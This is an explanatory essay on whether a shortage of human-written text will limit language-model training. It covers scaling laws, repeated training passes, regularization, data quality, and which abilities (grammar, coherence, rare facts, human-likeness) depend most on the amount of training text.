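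Developers now try to keep such pages out. Microsoft AI tries to remove AI-generated material from everything it collects. DeepSeek filtered out "batched auto-generated and templated content", as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports. Neither company can catch every machine-written page, and a strict filter will also remove some human writing that looks mechanical.

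The supply of text also varies widely between languages. Chinese has more than a billion speakers but makes up only about 1.3 per cent of web content. Applying that share to Epoch AI's 510 trillion tokens gives 6.6 trillion, of which 0.7 to 2.7 trillion would pass the quality cut. Even with the full allowance for repetition, that is at most about 13 trillion, well below the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used. The real supply is larger, because people write much Chinese text inside apps that search engines cannot index. Still, Chinese developers must get much of their training text from other languages and from computer code.

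Smaller languages have much less usable text. A language with a hundredth of the Chinese share would have between 7 and 27 billion usable tokens. The K2 Team used more than ten times as much for fine-tuning alone. Speakers of such a language already face a shortage, and the growth of training sets did not cause it.

### Chips and cost as the tighter limit

Growth in pretraining stalled in 2024 and 2025, and a lack of text is one possible reason. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests another, the amount of computation required. Each new GPT model from OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more computation than the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations to continue that trend, but it used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier.

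Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of that size would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for three months. Transformer cites another estimate that answering users took 44 per cent of the company's computing, which would have left about 280,000 chips for all training and research. OpenAI could also get similar gains from extra training in reasoning, for a tiny fraction of the cost.

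OpenAI could probably have found enough text for such a run, and chips were the tighter limit. Epoch AI calculates that its estimated effective stock of text could support a run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations at the best ratio of text to parameters. A run of $10^{27}$ is a fiftieth of that. Since the text needed grows with the square root of the computation, it would take about a seventh of the stock, or 42 trillion tokens. Meta reported using nearly as much for Scout. If OpenAI had overtrained the model tenfold, though, it would have needed about 130 trillion tokens, which is more than all the distinct text in Epoch AI's estimate, and it would have had to repeat some of the text.

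A shortage of chips can't explain everything that happened, because OpenAI had enough to train GPT-4.5 and many people still found it disappointing. You believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Transformer also reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result without the better methods that other companies had developed.

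He may be right. But a developer that had run out of good text and was adding worse text would also see its gains shrink, and the two cases would look alike from outside. The arithmetic about chips shows that there were enough tokens, but not whether the last ten trillion were useful. It also isn't fully independent of the text forecast, because Epoch AI supplied the main figures for both, and the Transformer article's writer had helped edit the Epoch AI update that the article draws on.

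The limit on chips is loosening. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. You's forecast is that no new run will reach $10^{27}$ operations before 2027. If the largest runs then grow as fast as the supply of chips, they will reach $5 \times 10^{28}$ a little over three years later, in 2030. On these figures, the lack of chips has delayed the shortage of text by about two years. A fall in spending on AI could delay it for much longer.

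### What would settle the matter

The simplest evidence would be how many distinct tokens developers used to train each of the largest models, and how many passes each model made over them. A company that has spare chips but still trains on the same text five or six times is probably short of text, while one that stops after a single pass is more likely to be short of chips or money, or to have found a better use for them.

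Prices could also show whether text is the limit that binds, without anyone's cooperation. Villalobos and colleagues observe that the leading laboratories spend far more on computing than on data, and they expect this to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck. Licensing deals such as Amazon's show that developers now pay for good text, but not yet that they would rather have another trillion tokens than another hundred thousand chips. That choice depends on how much worse a model becomes when its developer has spare chips but no new text to train it on.

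## How much is lost when no new text can be added

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has already gained most of the improvement in average prediction that more text can bring. Researchers estimate the remaining improvement with a scaling law, a formula they fit to the results of many small training runs and extend to larger ones. The remaining improvement is small, but models that differed by that much in average prediction have differed clearly in ability.

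### The scaling law

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this equation to the losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, because what people write is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by having a model too small to represent every pattern in the text, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by having too little text. In this formula, each of these two terms depends only on its own variable and shrinks as that variable grows.

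With the published constants, the equation is

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The text term is 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion, Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock. Twenty times more text would therefore lower the loss by 0.048, and any amount of text beyond that could lower it by at most another 0.036. Because the exponent is small, each doubling of the text reduces the term by only 18 per cent.

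These constants are less reliable than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the equation again. Their text term, $2085.43/D^{0.3658}$, falls faster than DeepMind's as $D$ grows, and their floor is higher. They traced the difference to two mistakes by the DeepMind team, which had rounded the text exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, inflating the term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens, and had used a fitting program that stopped before it reached the best values. The refitted equation also agrees better with the DeepMind team's other two methods, which put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the published equation implied about 70.

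| Constants | Floor | Text term at 15 trillion tokens | Text term at 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.084 | 0.036 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

The refit cuts the published figures by roughly two-thirds. It is the better fit, but neither equation can be trusted much at 300 trillion tokens, which is 600 times the 500 billion used in DeepMind's longest runs. The two equations' floors also differ by 0.13, which is more than the whole text term at 15 trillion tokens in either equation.

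### Why a small change in loss can matter

The average loss can barely change even when some predictions change a lot. For example, a model would lower its loss by 0.036 if it doubled the probability it gave the right token at one position in every 19 and changed nothing else. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of 1.4 billion parameters whose losses differed by only 0.03. At 6.6 per cent of positions, the better model gave the right token at least 2.7 times the probability the other did, and the reverse was true at 5.4 per cent. The better model also scored higher on six of eight tests of skill, including by 10.2 points on yes-or-no questions and 2.2 points on science questions.

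Two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, allow a comparison at a more useful scale. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. The published equation gives a loss of 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla, a difference of under 0.06. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 per cent and Chinchilla 67.6. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a larger collection of varied tests, Gopher averaged 54.4 per cent and Chinchilla 65.1.

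The gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is a useful yardstick because the two sets of constants nearly agree when gains are measured against it. Going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.048 under the published constants and 0.021 under the refitted ones. Going from Gopher to Chinchilla lowered it by 0.057 and 0.026 respectively. Under either set, the extra text would give about four-fifths of the Gopher-to-Chinchilla improvement. All the text beyond 300 trillion tokens would add at most another two-fifths to two-thirds of that improvement.

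This is only one pair of models, and the same fall in loss may not bring the same improvement in a model that is already much better. Chinchilla's improvement was also uneven. Its score rose from 49 to 67 per cent in conceptual physics but fell from 37 to 32 per cent in college mathematics. Still, losing four-fifths of such a step would matter to a developer.

### When only the model can grow

A developer with no new text can still build a larger model. Villalobos and colleagues explored this with a "toy model" that fixes the text at 300 trillion tokens, lets the number of parameters grow without limit, and calculates the loss with DeepMind's formula. The gains eventually level off at about what 100 times more computation would have achieved if the text had grown too.

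We can roughly reproduce this result by hand. If a developer divides computation optimally between model and text, the model and text terms of the loss are about the same size, because their exponents are close. (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that this closeness also keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant as computation grows.) An infinitely large model would remove the model term and leave the text term, so the removable loss would fall by about half. Halving it by scaling up both model and text would take about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, or about 50 times the computation, which is a little under two orders of magnitude.

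By the same formula, a model must be seven or eight times as large to achieve half of the gain, and roughly 800 times as large to achieve nine-tenths of it. If computation for training grew fourfold a year, as it has recently, a developer would need almost five years to train a model that large on fixed text. With enough text, the same improvement would take about two and a half years. A shortage would therefore halve the pace for some years before progress from this source nearly stopped, which is closer to the slowdown that Besiroglu described than to Grossman's halt.

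Two simplifications make even this a little optimistic. The toy model treats all 300 trillion tokens as fresh text, although about two-thirds of that is an allowance for repeated reading. It also assumes, as DeepMind's formula does, that the effects of model size and amount of text are independent. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption with five model sizes and four amounts of text between 100 and 400 million tokens, read repeatedly. Having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million worsened the larger models' predictions more, whereas the assumption implies the same effect on every model. Larger models therefore get less out of a fixed amount of text than DeepMind's formula implies.

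### Reading the same text again

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their equation to training runs that made less than one pass over the data, although they trained Chinchilla on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) began the systematic study of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They found that training on the same text for up to four passes is nearly as good as training on fresh text, that further passes bring worthwhile gains until about 16, and that gains stop at about 40.

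To describe this, they replaced the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number. If $U$ is the amount of distinct text and $R$ the number of extra passes after the first, then

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right)$$

The constant $R^{*}$ controls how quickly repetition loses its value. Early passes count almost in full, but no number of passes can bring the total above $U(1 + R^{*})$. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the experiments imply a ceiling of between 3 and 15 times the distinct text. If the ceiling is 15 times, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 are worth about 10, and 40 are worth about 14.

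Four passes over 15 trillion tokens would then count as about 55 trillion fresh tokens. According to the scaling law, that would give just over half the benefit of going to 300 trillion fresh tokens, under either set of constants. This is a large gain for a developer who needs only more computing power to get it.

The formula is flawed, though, because it never allows loss to rise. In practice, a model that goes over the same text too often begins to memorize it and predicts new text worse, which researchers call overfitting. Kim and colleagues saw this when they trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Its loss fell over the early passes and then rose. Enlarging the model helped little. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a tenfold increase in parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse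 than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues add that the 2023 team knew of the problem and left most of the overfitted runs out of its fit.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the damage directly. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 passes. They then compared each loss with what DeepMind's formula would give if every repeated token had been new. The simplest version of their correction adds a penalty to the loss:

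$$\text{penalty} = P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

Here $P$ is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per distinct token. The model still learns something from repeated text, so the text term keeps falling, but at some point the penalty rises faster than that term falls. In a fuller version of the formula, which fits better, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

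This changes what a developer with spare chips should do. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, DeepMind's formula gives a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes. The formula from 2023 gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three models, and their losses were 3.02, 2.96 and 2.88, so the largest model with the fewest passes did best. Using the new formula instead of DeepMind's lowered the loss by 0.14 without any new text, although such large differences are easier to find in models this small.

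Most developers mix a little scarce text, such as mathematics or a small language, with a lot of ordinary web text, and repeat the scarce text more. Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied such mixtures in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using more than 2,000 training runs and models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In their main experiments, they artificially limited the supply of German text and mixed it with unlimited English. The models could train on the German text 15 to 20 times before further repetition stopped helping, because the steady supply of new English kept them from memorizing it. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss before that point.

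This method helps developers who are short of one kind of text, but it is less useful to those who have run out of every kind, because it requires new text to mix in.

### Training that memorizes less

Regularization techniques discourage a model from memorizing. The most common is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, so that a pattern survives only if the text keeps reinforcing it. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, a value many have copied from earlier recipes. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. With that change, larger models were reliably better again, and the loss fell smoothly toward their estimated floor of 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues reached much the same advice using their penalty formula, in which raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the constant $P$ by about 70 per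 cent.

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by training several models on the same text, each with a different random start and text order, and averaging their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each, combined this way, got below the estimated floor for a single model of any size. With an unlimited number of models, the estimated floor was 3.34, or 3.27 if each was trained for more passes over the text with less weight decay. A likely explanation is that the text contains many useful clues and each model learns a different selection of them. Running many models for every answer would take a lot of computation, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

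Combining all the methods, with unlimited computation, would match the usual recipe with an estimated 5.17 times less text. This saving is in addition to any from repeated passes, which the usual recipe already included. But with training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, it would postpone a shortage by less than two years.

In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical web pages. Averaging the predictions of several models, each trained with repeated passes over 4 billion tokens, gave better results than ordinary training on the full set of 73 billion. Such methods may already be very useful for subjects where good text is scarce.

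### Do diffusion models learn more from old text?

Most language models predict text from left to right. When a diffusion language model is trained, the training program hides a random selection of tokens, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The selection changes on every pass over a page, so the model gets a different prediction task from the same text each time.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that diffusion models overtake ordinary ("autoregressive") ones when computation is plentiful and text is scarce. Ordinary models did better at first, but they overfitted as the number of passes over the text grew, while diffusion models kept improving. The paper gives a formula for the amount of computation at which diffusion models become the better choice. If this held at large scale, developers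 could make up for part of a text shortage by changing how they train.

The comparison had a weakness, however, because both kinds of model used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found to be far too weak for an ordinary model on repeated text. Xu and colleagues repeated it with models of 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. At the usual setting, the diffusion model again did better, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, this advantage disappeared, and the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. The ordinary model's small lead means little, because the figure for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss.

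*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It attributes most of diffusion models' advantage to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that ordinary models do as well or better when they have comparable protection against memorizing. Xu and colleagues then tried hiding tokens while training ordinary models that already had strong weight decay. It helped at every size, by 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, which they estimate to be worth 1.3 times as much distinct text. So hiding tokens gets more out of existing text, but far less than the first comparisons suggested, and developers don't need a diffusion model to benefit.

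### When the extra text is worse

All these formulas treat every token as equally good. A developer who has used the best text will have to add worse text and gain less from it than the text term implies.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add quality to the formula explicitly. They write the text term as

$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}$$

where $Q$ is 1 for perfectly clean text and lower for worse text, and $\gamma$ measures how much quality matters. In the simplest case, $Q$ is the share of tokens that are free of errors. They motivate this with a standard result about learning from yes-or-no labels: if 10 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, the data is worth only 64 per cent as much as clean data. Language models turned out to be more forgiving. In experiments with translation and web text, at seven levels of added noise, the effective amount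 of text fell less than in proportion to its quality. Random errors are a crude substitute for what is wrong with most web pages, though. A page of fluent advertising may contain no errors at all.

Accepting worse text can still be better than repeating good text too often. Sedova and colleagues used a quality filter to select the top 1 per cent of a web collection, which gave them 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, this selection led to a loss of 2.80 on the kind of text the filter was built to find, while accepting the top 10 per cent led to a better loss of 2.33. If the smaller set made up a tenth of that training, the model would have gone through it about 115 times. The German experiments in *Repetition over Diversity* favoured the stricter filter, but they compared several passes over strictly filtered text with a single pass over more loosely filtered text. A developer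 probably does best to filter strictly when the passes are few and to loosen the filter as their number grows.

### From small experiments to the largest models

Lovelace and colleagues repeated at most 6 billion distinct tokens, and most of the other recent experiments used far fewer. The large training sets of 2026 are thousands of times bigger. DeepMind also had difficulty testing at full size in 2022, because training cost so much that Hoffmann and colleagues had only Gopher and Chinchilla to compare.

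The small experiments also exaggerate overfitting because their models are large relative to their data. Kim and colleagues typically trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, or 1.5 parameters per token. A conventional large model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, and an overtrained one has even fewer. In the simple penalty formula, the damage from each extra pass depends on that ratio, so it would be 30 times smaller for the conventional model if the constant $P$ stayed the same. A developer with tens of trillions of tokens could therefore probably train on them several times with little harm, as Villalobos and colleagues assume. Overfitting would become a problem later, as the developer enlarged the model without adding text.

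The same reasoning makes the fivefold saving in text doubtful for the largest models. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from their results that the saving would persist with more text. But much of it came from reducing severe overfitting, and a model with 20 tokens per parameter overfits less to begin with. The general findings seem more reliable than the numbers: repetition helps for a while, larger models memorize sooner, and stronger regularization delays the damage.

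Even at full scale, a model trained on repeated text might reach the same loss as one trained on new text and still know less, because more passes over the old text can't teach it facts that the text doesn't contain.

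## Which abilities need the most text

The argument for welcoming a shortage assumes that it would stop models' writing from becoming more human-like. A model's loss can't show whether this is true, because it averages over both wording and knowledge. Researchers have instead measured abilities one at a time. Some trained models on different amounts of text, and others counted how often the training text mentions the answer to a question.

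### Grammar

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tested versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. RoBERTa is a model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. The paper measured grammar with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ by one edit, and only one is acceptable English. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

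The table shows the overall score and the scores for three of the twelve kinds of grammar in the test. Each figure for training sets of up to a billion words is the average of three models.

| Words of training text | All of BLiMP | Determiners and nouns | Islands | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 65.8 |
| 10 million | 72.0 | 90.7 | 50.6 | 61.3 |
| 100 million | 78.4 | 94.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
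| 1 billion | 81.8 | 95.7 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| 30 billion | 85.4 | 97.0 | 80.7 | 69.8 |
| (People) | 88.6 | 92.2 | 84.9 | 86.6 |

Most of the overall gain comes from the first 100 million words, or about 125 million tokens. Going from 100 million words to 30 billion added only seven points and left the model about three points below people. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 120,000 times as much text as those first 100 million words.

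The columns differ because some constructions are much rarer than others. Determiners have to agree with their nouns ("these books", not "these book") in a large share of English sentences, and models had nearly mastered this after 10 million words. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of. One can ask "Who did you say Ann met?" but not "Who did you leave before Ann met?" Such questions are uncommon and link words that are far apart. Models still scored at about chance after 10 million words, and they gained 19 points between 100 million and 30 billion. The quantifier pairs test contrasts such as "nobody ate more than two cookies", which is fine, and "nobody ate at least two cookies", which is odd. Scores on these pairs hardly changed over a 30,000-fold increase in text, so a lack of text may not be the problem.

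The models needed much more text for understanding than for grammar. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned them on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes yes-or-no questions about a passage. On most of the tasks, scores rose fastest after a billion words of training text and were still climbing at 30 billion. Scores on a test of common sense, in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, improved little before a billion words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people get most of their common sense from outside language, so a learner with only text needs far more text to acquire it.

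They also report an earlier team's result that points the other way. Models with about 500 million words of text did roughly as well on such tasks as models with 34 billion when both trained for the same number of steps, which meant the models with less text reread it many times. For understanding, then, the amount of training may matter more than the amount of distinct text, at least on this scale.

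### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers have competed each year to train the best model on 100 million words or fewer, roughly the amount of language a person hears while growing up. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but did not come close to it on general language understanding. Entries mostly scored between 50 and 54 per cent on a test of everyday knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

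Two other abilities were weak. Larger models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but the organizers found this too unreliable in small-data models to use in the contest. Earlier research suggests that the mechanism behind this ability forms only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The models did poorly on a test of conversational good sense. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but both fell well short of children. They were worst at judging how much information a reply should contain, a skill that has more to do with substance than with fluency.

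Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) are sceptical of this line of research in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. They observe that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally score below humans on grammar tests. Contest entrants may train on their text ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once, and the winner of the second contest got only about 19 per cent of its text from transcribed speech. They also question the use of sentence pairs as a test, because the probability a model gives a sentence may depend mainly on its meaning, and because people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative. These are good reasons to doubt that the models learn as children do, but they matter less for the effect of a text shortage, since small-data and large-data models take the same test and developers are free to train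 on the same text repeatedly.

In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) accept part of the criticism. They conclude from the first contest that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized dataset, but not yet through mechanisms that a human mind could plausibly use.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) compares small French and English models trained on child-directed speech with others trained on Wikipedia. The models trained on Wikipedia consistently did better on tasks about meaning, while child-directed speech improved judgements of grammar when the model learned a single language.

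### Stories that hold together

Writing several sentences that belong together is harder than recognizing a good one. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained very small models to do this harder task. The training text was a large set of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Eldan and Li then gave the trained models the openings of about 50 new stories and asked GPT-4 to grade the continuations out of ten.

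| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| One of the best TinyStories models | 8.6 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Two models continued a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters had Tom reply, "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter." A TinyStories model with 28 million parameters had Jane say the soup was too bitter and Tom offer her bread and cheese instead.

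As the models grew, grammar levelled off first. Consistency with a story's opening came later, and even the largest model was still well short of GPT-4 in creativity. Eldan and Li varied the size of the model, not the amount of text, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about a text shortage. It suggests that earlier small models wrote badly because their training text covered so many subjects, and that a model can learn to write simple, coherent prose without such breadth.

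Two features of the design make the small models look better than they are. The stories they learned from were written by models trained on an enormous amount of human text, and GPT-4 may give high marks to prose that resembles its own. A model with a small child's vocabulary is also far from able to write a convincing letter to a newspaper.

### Facts that few pages mention

Learning a fact depends mainly on how often it appears in the training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for several large text collections and compared the counts with the answers of models trained on those collections.

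BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned the names in both the question and its answer, and over 55 per cent when 10,000 did. That is about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. The true number of useful documents is smaller, because only a third of 300 matching documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

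Kandpal and colleagues provide good evidence that a model's knowledge of a fact comes from mentions of it in the training text. They found that people who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. They also chose questions about facts ranging from rare to common, deleted all the matching documents from a training set and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that many documents had covered but changed little on the rare ones, which the original model had mostly got wrong anyway.

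The slope also shows that adding text helps slowly. If new text mentioned every fact as often as old text does, doubling the training set would add about three points and multiplying it by twenty would add 13. A different collection of text would not help much more, because the same facts are rare everywhere. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions by number of matching documents in five collections, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. A much larger model would not be practical either. By their extrapolation, matching people on rare questions would take a model with $10^{18}$ parameters, or a million trillion. These figures come from 2022 models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Today's largest training sets are many times bigger, so a fact that was rare in BLOOM's training set may now be well covered, but other facts will still be rare.

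BLOOM probably had trouble with rare questions because its training text seldom covered the answers, not because it lacked room to store them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts of the form "USA, capital, Washington D.C." and found that they could store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. BLOOM could hold 25 times as much, although ordinary web text also fills a model with much that nobody will ask about. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored significantly more knowledge when each training page began with the name of its website, which helped the models learn more from sites rich in facts.

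*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses models' factual knowledge to estimate their undisclosed sizes, cites two other recent findings. A newer measurement found that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Another team estimated that a model with about a trillion parameters would need 100 passes over the facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to memorize them all.

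A model usually needs to see a fact many times to learn it, and training on the same text repeatedly can provide some of that repetition. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that a developer who cares about factual questions might do better with less text and more passes through it. A developer short of new text would be training this way already. Accuracy on rare facts in the text might then rise for a while, until overfitting outweighed the benefit. More passes would not teach the model about events after the text was collected.

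### Passing for a person

In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and decides whether the other party is a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports on one run as a public online game. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7 per cent of games with the best prompt tried, compared with 66 per cent for real people. The rate was 22 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and 20 per cent for GPT-3.5.

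ELIZA was not trained on any text, so its narrow win over GPT-3.5 shows that this test depends little on training text. The judges' reasons support this, since they based 35 per cent of their decisions mainly on linguistic style and 27 per cent on social and emotional traits. Judges can recognise a chatbot by answers that are too correct or too polite.

For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the researchers started with the most successful prompt from an earlier study and revised it after reading transcripts and verdicts. They also gave the model a name, a home town and the languages it was supposed to speak, and delayed its messages.

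*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) uses the stricter format that Alan Turing first proposed, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine and must say which is which. GPT-4.5 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 both passed when prompted to adopt a human-like persona. Both undergraduate judges and judges recruited through a paid research site picked GPT-4.5 over the real person more often than chance. Without the persona, the judges from the research site still couldn't reliably tell either model from a person, but the undergraduates could.

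The model's pass held up in both groups only when it was given a page of instructions for adopting a persona, although it had read the same training text with and without them. The researchers add that a developer could build in the same behaviour through fine-tuning. Pretraining on many kinds of human writing presumably lets a model imitate different voices, and more text may partly explain the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But those two models also differ in other ways, and the test can't separate the causes.

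Further gains on this test would not need more text. Judges may also improve, since people in the 2023 game who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds, were better at spotting them.

### Reading like a person

Psychologists use a different measure of human-likeness, which is how well a model predicts where readers slow down. People slow down at words they don't expect, so if a model's predictions resemble theirs, it should give those words a low probability. The model's loss on a word measures how low that probability was.

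In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2023) compared how well models of different sizes predicted human reading times at different points in training. Most models of a modern size did best after about two billion tokens. With more training, they predicted reading times less well, even though they kept getting better at predicting text. Oh and Schuler attribute this mainly to the amount of training text. A likely reason is that a model trained on billions of pages can easily predict names and technical terms that make a person pause.

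Two billion tokens is less than a seven-thousandth of what the K2 Team used. Judged by reading-time scores, more text has been making models less like human readers for years. The BabyLM results make this pattern slightly less clear, since Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between those scores and the number of words in training, at scales where one might expect a steady rise. The scores also describe a model's expectations, which people don't see when they read its prose.

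### Sameness and style

Model prose can also be less varied than human prose. When Eldan and Li asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for children's stories, the results were very repetitive, even at settings that make unlikely words more common. To get variety, they had to include in each request a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from a list of about 1,500 words. They sometimes also asked for a plot twist or a bad ending.

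One source of the problem was that the program chose the most probable token every time, and models trained on the same stories mostly gave the highest probability to the same tokens. Given the start of a story about a pumpkin, the researchers' own small models, which came in several sizes, all continued it with a little girl who talks to the pumpkin. Drawing tokens at random gave a different story but slightly worse writing.

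More text might not fix this repetitiveness. It helps a model estimate more accurately what people usually write next, but a model that favours the most likely words will still produce what people usually write. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than the small models and was still repetitive. Post-training may add to the repetition by rewarding answers that most raters like, but Eldan and Li did not test a version of GPT-4 without it.

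Creativity may need more text than grammar does. Eldan and Li infer from the gap in creativity scores that creativity keeps improving with model and dataset size after grammar has stopped improving. If so, a shortage of text could hold back literary quality, as Andersen feared. The evidence is thin, since it rests on one model's scores for stories written in a toddler's vocabulary.

### What post-training can change

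Two entries to the BabyLM workshop trained small models with feedback. One used pairs of better and worse replies from conversations between children and their carers. The model became better at choosing a fitting reply, but its scores for grammar and world knowledge stayed the same. A second training method for the same problem had mixed effects and sometimes made the model unstable. In the other entry, a larger model scored the small model's stories for readability, coherence and creativity, and the small model was trained on those scores. With under a million words of this practice, it improved about as much at keeping a story coherent as a model does with 100 million words of ordinary training.

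The larger model in that experiment had learned from a great deal of human text, so the method still depends on human writing. But the experiment shows that a developer who already has one good model can use it to teach another model style and coherence with hardly any new human text. Neither method teaches a model facts, such as who designed the Chrysler Building.

### What a shortage would hold back

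Grossman's first premise looks weak for English and other languages with plenty of text. Grammar and coherent everyday prose need a tiny fraction of the text that developers have already used, and instructions or post-training can make a model sound more human. A developer who found no new text could still build models that write as convincingly as before, and could keep improving some of these abilities. The shortage would mainly limit what models know about rare and recent facts. It would have a smaller effect on their use of unusual constructions and perhaps on literary invention.

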